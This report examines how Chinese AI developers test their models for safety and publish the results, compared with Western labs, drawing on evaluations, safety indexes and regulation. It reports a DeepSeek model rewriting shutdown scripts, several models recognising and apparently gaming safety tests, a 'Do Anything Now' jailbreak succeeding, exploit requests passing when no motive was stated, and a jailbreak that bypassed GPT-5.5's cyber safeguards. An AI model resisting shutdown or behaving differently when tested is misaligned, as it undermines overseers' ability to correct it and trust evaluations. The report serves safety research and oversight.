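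Repeated releases without published test results can be stronger evidence that a lab doesn't test. If a lab tests either all of its models or none of them, and publishes one test in ten at random, ten releases without results would lower the chance that it tests from 50% to about 26%. But companies don't decide at random. If a lab has a policy of never publishing, we learn no more about whether it tests from its tenth release without results than from its first.

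The count rules out the possibility that the nine companies tested most of their releases and published most of the results. The share of releases with a published result equals the share that were tested multiplied by the share of tested releases with published results. If the companies tested half of their releases, they published results for only about 7% of those. If they tested a tenth, they published results for about 36%.

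Economists have a respectable argument for the second premise, which they call unravelling. Companies with the best results publish them to attract customers. Customers then suspect the companies that haven't published, so those with the next best results publish too, and eventually only companies with something to hide stay silent. This works only if customers care about the result and avoid companies that don't publish it. GLM-5.3 has hundreds of thousands of downloads a month even though its model card gives no refusal rate, which suggests that many users of open-weight models don't.

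### Tests with private results

All nine companies have to run ordinary behavioural tests on their public services for the Chinese state, so it would be a mistake to conclude from missing results that Baidu or Tencent never checks its main chatbot for harmful answers.

SemiAnalysis also found ten releases whose developers claimed to have evaluated the model but gave no figures. These claims are weak evidence that testing took place, because a company can easily make one and outsiders can't check it. Still, it would be odd to treat them as evidence that it didn't.

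A developer can publish a missing result after a model's release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Z.ai then published its results for GLM-5.2 on three cyber benchmarks on 14 August, 59 days after releasing the model, as a comparison in the model card for GLM-5.3. It may have run these tests before the June launch or only while preparing the August one, and a search in July would have found no results in either case.

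CAICT's anonymous results are further evidence that models are tested even when the public can't tell which score belongs to which model. In the last quarter of 2024, the institute tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a review of three Chinese safety benchmarks, reports that CAICT did not publicly attribute the scores to companies.

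In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models, including nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, ChinAI reported. CAICT mostly withheld which model got which rating, but at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk, because 11 models got those ratings and only six of the models tested came from DeepSeek and Zhipu.

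CAICT has occasionally named a model. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. It also reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. A 200% rise means the rate tripled, which is much less alarming if it went from 1% to 3% than if it went from 20% to 60%.

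Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, read CAICT's updates in 2025 and inferred from what they left out that the scope of its benchmark was shrinking. He corrected himself after finding detailed safety assessments of coding models that he had missed in a longer CAICT report. A survey of 857 releases could also miss such tests, since even a specialist who translates Chinese writing on AI overlooked them.

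### Signs that dangerous-capability testing is thin

The evidence for private testing mostly concerns harmful content, jailbreaks and coding. There is much less evidence that companies privately test whether their models could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Only three of the documents SemiAnalysis found covered either danger. The clearest hint of further testing was a 2025 press report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated frontier risks.

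Chinese rules add little pressure to run such tests. They rely mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time, according to an interview cited by ChinAI with Zhang Linghan, a professor who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law.

The behavior of released models is further evidence. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026), the Singapore-based lab Neo Research tried a three-year-old jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" on several Chinese models. The jailbreak, which tells a model to ignore its safety training, worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted it. Any serious jailbreak test would include such a well-known attack, so DeepSeek probably either didn't run one or released the model despite the result. Alibaba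 had evidently done some work on jailbreaks, even though it rarely publishes safety results.

Outside evaluators are critical of what developers do publish. When Concordia AI launched a platform for monitoring 15 leading developers around the world, it complained that their self-assessments lacked standardisation and independent verification, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to three companies, including DeepSeek. The index also covers governance and other matters, so the grade is only indirect evidence about testing. If the graders marked companies down for publishing little, it would also be circular to use the grade as evidence that a company with no published results didn't test.

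Private behavioural testing is therefore close to certain for the companies' main chatbots, while private dangerous-capability testing is possible but poorly supported.

### How far outside testers fill the gap

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is one of the most detailed outside tests of a Chinese model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, without the filters that Z.ai might add to its hosted service. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to make sure it had set the model up correctly.

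CAISI ran its cyber capability tests on versions of the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The tests included ExploitBench, which Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3, and CTF-Archive, a set of "capture the flag" challenges in which the model must break into a practice system.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
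| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Z.ai later reported a score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, three percentage points above CAISI's figure. This is close agreement given that their set-ups were not identical, and it makes Z.ai's other cyber scores more believable.

CAISI then tested the safeguards with 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, made first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks it was given, which ask for an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. An attacker would therefore do better to leave out the motive than to use a jailbreak.

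CAISI also tested whether instructions planted in emails, calendar events and documents could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed American models.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. Even this careful assessment therefore does not establish how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

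Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 covers more risks. DeepSeek paid for it, but Concordia AI reported that the two agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not review or veto the findings. The testers sent prompts to the model through an API, with and without guardrails, and compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's April predecessor. They also checked the logs for signs that the model had recognised a test, refused a task it could do, or found an unintended shortcut.

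| Area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit flaws, but cannot complete an attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but less than the strongest models about hazardous compounds |
| Manipulation | Easier to spot than its predecessor, but less inclined than other models to avoid harmful persuasion |
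| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself |

In the most widely reported finding, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a similar finding by a Chinese AI-safety group, that DeepSeek's latest model was safer than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

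When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. A hypothetical model that scored 90 in ordinary testing could therefore score between 25 and 50 against these attacks. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points.

Other groups add to this evidence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute outside the nine companies, published a broad assessment of frontier risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In early 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring platform showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to its *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

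Outside testing fills only a small part of the gap. Dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist", according to Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Ubicloud commissioned such a study, so it had some reason to stress how rare they are. But outside testers concentrate on a few flagships, and even 50 full assessments, each of a different release, would cover less than 6% of the 857 releases. Some projects also stop adding new models. When ChinAI checked in 2025, two of the three Chinese benchmarks it reviewed had not added any for well over a year.

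Outside testers usually test a model after its release, as they did with GLM-5.3. They can supply some of the results a developer might have published about a finished open-weight model, but they can't find out what the developer knew when it decided to release the model.

### Why a published pass can mislead

Likewise, a model with a good published result is not necessarily safe. If Z.ai had published only GLM-5.2's refusal rate for openly malicious cyber requests, the model would have looked well protected, and readers would not have learned that it helps build exploits when the request doesn't mention a crime.

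A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Neo Research examined this in June 2026 with a test that Anthropic developed. The test puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or its continued operation, to see whether it does something harmful. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for "evaluation awareness", Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, at nearly 80%.

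Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, described evaluation awareness as a model's understanding that someone is testing it. The Next Web reported that the models also adjusted their behaviour. Recognising a test makes a good result less reliable, but it doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have behaved badly. Similarly, a student who knows that a fire alarm is a drill may still leave the building as they would in a real fire.

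If recognition does change behaviour, the effect can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it does not recognise as tests, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60 of 100 tests, it will misbehave in about four of the other 40, and its developer will report a rate of 4%. If it becomes better at spotting tests and recognises 80, the reported rate will fall to 2%, and the model will look twice as safe for that reason alone.

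A model that recognises a test could also score worse than it should. If it takes a shutdown scenario for a puzzle, it might rewrite the script because that seems to be the solution. Concordia AI often saw V4 Pro 0813 recognise its shutdown tests, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 40%.

According to Chow, Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness (the ability to recognise a test) to nearly the American level within a few months. Neo Research attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning rather than greater honesty. If that is right, models will recognise tests more often as they improve, and a published pass from 2026 may deserve less trust than one from 2023. Developers can make tests more realistic and report how often the model recognised them, as Concordia AI did.

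### Whether companies should publish

Thorough testing that a company keeps private still does some good if it leads the company to fix a problem. But outsiders can't tell this company from one that did no testing. They also can't point out mistakes, such as questions that were too easy or an obvious attack that the company left out. The case for publishing is strongest for open-weight models, because the people who download them take over responsibility for the safeguards and need to know where the model is weak.

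Companies can object that publishing costs money. That is a fair objection to testing all eight sizes of a model family in depth, but it is much weaker once the tests have been run, because a short summary costs little compared with the testing. Secrecy can also raise the total cost. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety analyses for its most capable models, so organisations abroad may have to run their own tests before using those models for high-risk work, as ChinaTechNews pointed out. If 20 customers repeat a test the developer has already run, each pays for work that a few published pages could have spared them.

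The worry about helping attackers is more serious. A report with a working jailbreak or the exact steps for making a pathogen would do harm, and published test questions can end up in training data, where later models may learn to recognise them. These are reasons to withhold details, but developers can still publish results. CAISI, for example, kept its biology questions private and published how GLM-5.2 compared with other models. A developer could also delay describing a specific flaw until it has fixed it. Old copies of open-weight models keep the flaw, so some details may have to stay private permanently.

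Commercial secrecy is a weaker justification for withholding safety results. A company may have a good reason to hide how it trains a model to refuse, but a refusal rate reveals very little about the method. The same companies publish coding and mathematics scores at nearly every launch, so they don't regard test scores as secret in general. They more likely fear that a bad safety score would drive customers to a rival that publishes nothing. That fear is reasonable for a company acting alone, but it would largely disappear if regulators or large customers demanded the same results from every developer.

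## How Western developers compare

The nine companies that China Economic Review lists are all Chinese, and the reported findings include no rate comparable to the 3.6% figure for OpenAI, Google or any other developer outside China. Anyone who says that Chinese developers publish fewer safety results than Western ones is relying on other evidence, which is fairly good for the three leading American developers and much weaker for the rest.

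### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of Western and Chinese developers would count either every model size and dated version or only flagships for both groups. People often compare one famous Western model and its long system card with the whole Chinese total, in which a tiny Qwen model counts as much as a flagship.

A comparison with Western developers would also need one definition of a result. SemiAnalysis counts a single toxicity score, and many Western documents with little detail would also qualify under that definition. The comparison would be inconsistent if it required dangerous-capability tests from Alibaba but accepted any system card from Google.

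The years each count covers matter because system cards are fairly new. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and few developers had done anything similar before then. The Chinese total includes releases from 2021 and 2022, so starting the Western count in 2024 would unfairly favor Western developers.

Open-weight models should be compared with other open-weight models. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, while the best American models run only on their developers' servers. The closest Western equivalents of Qwen are Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss, rather than Claude.

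As Chinese models improve, it is becoming harder to excuse gaps in their testing on the grounds that weaker models need less of it, though that argument may excuse some of the gaps in earlier years. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, although CAISI later found it well behind Opus 4.8 at building exploits.

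### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies about twice a year. Its staff collect evidence on each company, mostly from public documents, and independent experts then give letter grades in six areas. The overall score is the average of the six grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

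The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, covered eight companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, added the French developer Mistral and used 37 indicators. The table shows overall scores from both editions and the July grades for two of the six areas.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms |
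|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored far above the others in the index, averaging 2.32 in July. The three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, almost the same as the 0.77 average for Meta, xAI and Mistral. The index leaves out the other six companies in the SemiAnalysis count, including ByteDance and Moonshot.

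Risk assessment is the area closest to what SemiAnalysis counted. It covers whether a company tests its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to bring out the model's full abilities, and whether outsiders check the work. All three Chinese companies got an F. But the graders relied mainly on what companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

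Grades in two other areas also depend heavily on publication. One area covers companies' published safety frameworks, and the other covers how openly they share information.

The current harms grade depends much more on conduct. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks of model behaviour, which outsiders can run even if the developer publishes nothing. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- in this category, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta, xAI and Mistral. The gap between Z.ai and OpenAI is 2.3 grade points in risk assessment but only 0.3 in current harms, which suggests that Chinese and American models differ less in behaviour than in documentation.

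That comparison is imperfect because the current harms grade also covers privacy, military work and safety incidents. For example, the graders considered lawsuits linking OpenAI's products to self-harm. A company with hundreds of millions of users will have more such cases than a company with few users, even if their models are equally safe.

The institute also tried to avoid penalising Chinese companies for operating under different laws. It gave the graders a summary of Chinese rules for each area, and in December they praised several practices that those rules require. In July the graders said the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, so Chinese law seems to have helped these scores.

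Small changes between editions mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after losing 0.03 points, and the panel of graders had changed slightly. The July edition used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so Z.ai got no credit for the cyber scores it published with GLM-5.3 in August, and DeepSeek got none for its December policy.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton run a broader index of what AI developers disclose. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Chinese companies for the first time. Each company gets a score out of 100 based on 100 indicators, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

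The table gives the scores of the eight companies most relevant here, as listed by Stanford CRFM and the news site Aigazine. The list of models comes from a companion page, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Company | Model scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 |
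| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 |

The two Chinese companies average 29, and the five American companies in the table average about 33. Judged by this index alone, Chinese developers appear slightly less open than their large American rivals. IBM scored 95, but it doesn't compete at the frontier, so its score is a poor guide to how open the frontier companies are.

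This index measures only what companies publish, but much of what it covers is unrelated to safety tests. Companies gain points for describing their training data, energy use and model design. OpenAI, Google and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models. DeepSeek, which publishes detailed technical reports, scored higher. A company can therefore make up for missing safety results by explaining how it built its model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* likewise warns that openness doesn't guarantee transparency.

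The way the researchers gathered information may also have favoured some companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports and could gain points by disclosing new facts. The researchers compiled the reports for Alibaba and DeepSeek themselves, with help from an AI agent that looked for documents they had missed. But they did the same for Anthropic, which still scored higher than the other large American developers.

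### Five Western flagships at launch

Neither index records whether a safety document came out on launch day. For a small like-for-like comparison, we can use the flagship models that the December 2025 safety index assessed for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, plus Meta's Llama 4. All five are from 2025 and have since been replaced, but the dates of their safety documents are settled.

| Model | Public launch in 2025 | First safety document | Dangerous-capability tests |
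|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | Same day | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August | Same day | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April | Same day | Described in words, without scores |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 22 days later | Yes, with details in later documents |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 42 days later | Yes |

The table is an illustration, not a sample. It covers flagships, the models developers are most likely to document, so it can't be compared with the 3.6%.

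Three of the five flagships had a safety document at launch, and all five had one within six weeks. Llama 4 is a borderline case. Meta wrote that it had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks and had found no plausible catastrophic cyber risk, but it gave no figures. A strict reader could treat this as a general assurance, which would leave two flagships with a result at launch.

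The safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1, a model of the same generation, came out 240 days after the model. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute was still advising DeepSeek and Alibaba to publish system cards and basic model evaluations. Western and Chinese developers therefore differ widely in the safety testing they publish for flagship models.

### Late and missing documents

Western developers have had clear lapses too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and called it experimental. The model card that followed in April was short and gave little detail on dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments from the Seoul AI summit.

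Part of that dispute was about which day counts as the launch. People had been using the model since March, but Google declared it generally available only in June, two months after publishing the first card. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 raises the same problem.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. About a month later, the company published some refusal and jailbreak scores for GPT-4.1 on a web page, so SemiAnalysis would probably count the model as having a post-launch result.

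xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published its model card for Grok 4 on 20 August 2025. The 42-day delay happens to equal the median delay that SemiAnalysis found among Chinese models with post-launch results. One model proves nothing about American developers in general, but it does show that a six-week delay isn't peculiar to China.

The three companies' safety reporting has since diverged. In July 2026, graders for the Future of Life Institute considered OpenAI's risk coverage the broadest of any company. Google DeepMind's model cards gave somewhat less detail than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but the company was far ahead of those below it. xAI's assessment had "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, and the company didn't answer the institute's survey.

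The American government now also sees some models before the public does. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on 9 July. Early access makes testing before release more likely, but doesn't oblige the government to publish its findings.

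### Small models and open weights

Western companies also release many minor models, which would fare just as badly under SemiAnalysis's rule. GPT-4.1 came in three sizes and had no system card, so it would have added three entries without a result at launch.

We can apply the rule to ten language models that OpenAI released from April to August 2025: o3, o4-mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, two sizes of gpt-oss, and three sizes of GPT-5. OpenAI published safety results at launch for all of them except the GPT-4.1 models, a rate of 70%.

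That rate would be lower in a full count, because OpenAI also releases dated updates, speech models and embedding models, many of them without a safety document. Adding ten releases with no results would lower the rate to 35%, and it would take about 184 to lower it to 3.6%. One company over four months can't represent Western developers over almost six years, but the example suggests that counting variants doesn't explain the whole difference.

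Open-weight models from Western companies have a mixed record. Google's 2024 model card for Gemma 2 gives toxicity and bias scores for all three model sizes, so each would count. Google reported tests of hacking skills only for the largest, which solved 34 of 76 challenges in one set. For Gemma 3, Google described its safety findings mostly in general terms for the whole family. If SemiAnalysis required a result for each size, most Gemma 3 models might not count.

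OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best Western example. Before releasing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI made the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and cyberattacks through fine-tuning, to imitate what a determined attacker could do with a downloaded copy. OpenAI found that even this version stayed below the level it classes as high risk, and published the results.

These cases show that a developer can publish safety results on the same day it releases weights. But Mistral, a Western company known for open weights, received the same F for risk assessment as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

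### What Western law makes public

Until 2026, American developers published system cards voluntarily. California's SB 53 changed this on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

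A specific summary of this kind would count as an at-launch result under SemiAnalysis's definition, but developers can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, so some summaries may be too vague to count. SB 53 also doesn't cover models trained with less computing power, such as most of the variants that lower the Chinese rate.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers less time to report serious incidents. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, focus more on informing the regulator than on informing the public.

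| Law | What developers must publish | What goes only to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and their results | Serious incidents within 15 days, and assessments of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Summary of training data | Test results, on request, and serious incidents for the most powerful models |

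Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, and publish a summary if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore hold test results that the public never sees, much as Chinese regulators do. The Future of Life Institute advised Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta to consider signing the code.

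All three sets of rules can in principle apply to Chinese companies. EU law applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. New York's act covers models deployed in the state, and SB 53 defines developers by computing power and revenue rather than nationality.

The size thresholds exclude many Chinese models. The number of operations used in training is roughly six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. California's threshold is about 30 times that. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, about three times V3's total. Below that level, developers of free open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation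 that would contain their test results.

Newer Chinese models may have crossed the EU threshold, and EU regulators can also designate a model that falls below it. Enforcement is harder. Regulators can fine Alibaba's European cloud business, but they have little power over a Hangzhou start-up that uploads model weights to a website and sells nothing in Europe.

US federal law could go further. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three bills, none of them yet law, that would set up a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. An earlier version of one of them, the Frontier Act, would have required every frontier developer to publish transparency reports, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

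### Explanations for the gap

The lack of a law requiring Chinese companies to publish more doesn't explain why they published less than Western companies in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published dangerous-capability results for some of their models in those years, when American law didn't require it. They had made voluntary commitments, but so had Z.ai and MiniMax. Legal differences will become a more convincing explanation as SB 53 and similar laws take effect.

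Business models probably explain more. Anthropic and OpenAI sell hosted models to large companies, whose lawyers and security teams ask for evidence of safety before signing a contract. Stanford CRFM found that developers selling mainly to businesses disclose considerably more than others. A company that gives its weights away has fewer customers who can insist on a safety report. Mistral's low grades are consistent with this, though gpt-oss shows that a company with enough staff and money can also publish safety results for open-weight models.

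Limited resources may also be a factor. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, reports that several people its staff spoke to argued that American chip restrictions can undermine safety. A lab that is short of chips will be tempted to use them for training. But a refusal test with 1,000 prompts needs very little computing power compared with training a model, so a chip shortage does little to justify publishing no safety tests.

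Asia Society also reported that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority. If so, part of the gap does reflect what the companies care about. A lab that sees safety as compliance will run the tests its regulator wants, file the results and stop there. Its model may still refuse most harmful requests, which fits the fairly good marks Z.ai and Alibaba received for current harms.

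Western safety documents also deserve scrutiny, because the companies that write them decide what to test and whether the results are good enough. In April 2026, the British AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that bypassed all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said its own tests confirmed that it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly verify the final version. Customers therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

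Graders for the Future of Life Institute made the same criticism more broadly, saying that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after the model had been broadly used inside the company.

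Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A long system card is less reassuring if the company no longer promises to pause when the results are bad.

Even so, the British institute could challenge OpenAI's safeguards partly because OpenAI had made specific claims about them and given it access. Most Chinese releases come with no such claims for outsiders to check. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors can choose their own tests and publish what they find, American developers will lose some control over how the public sees their models.
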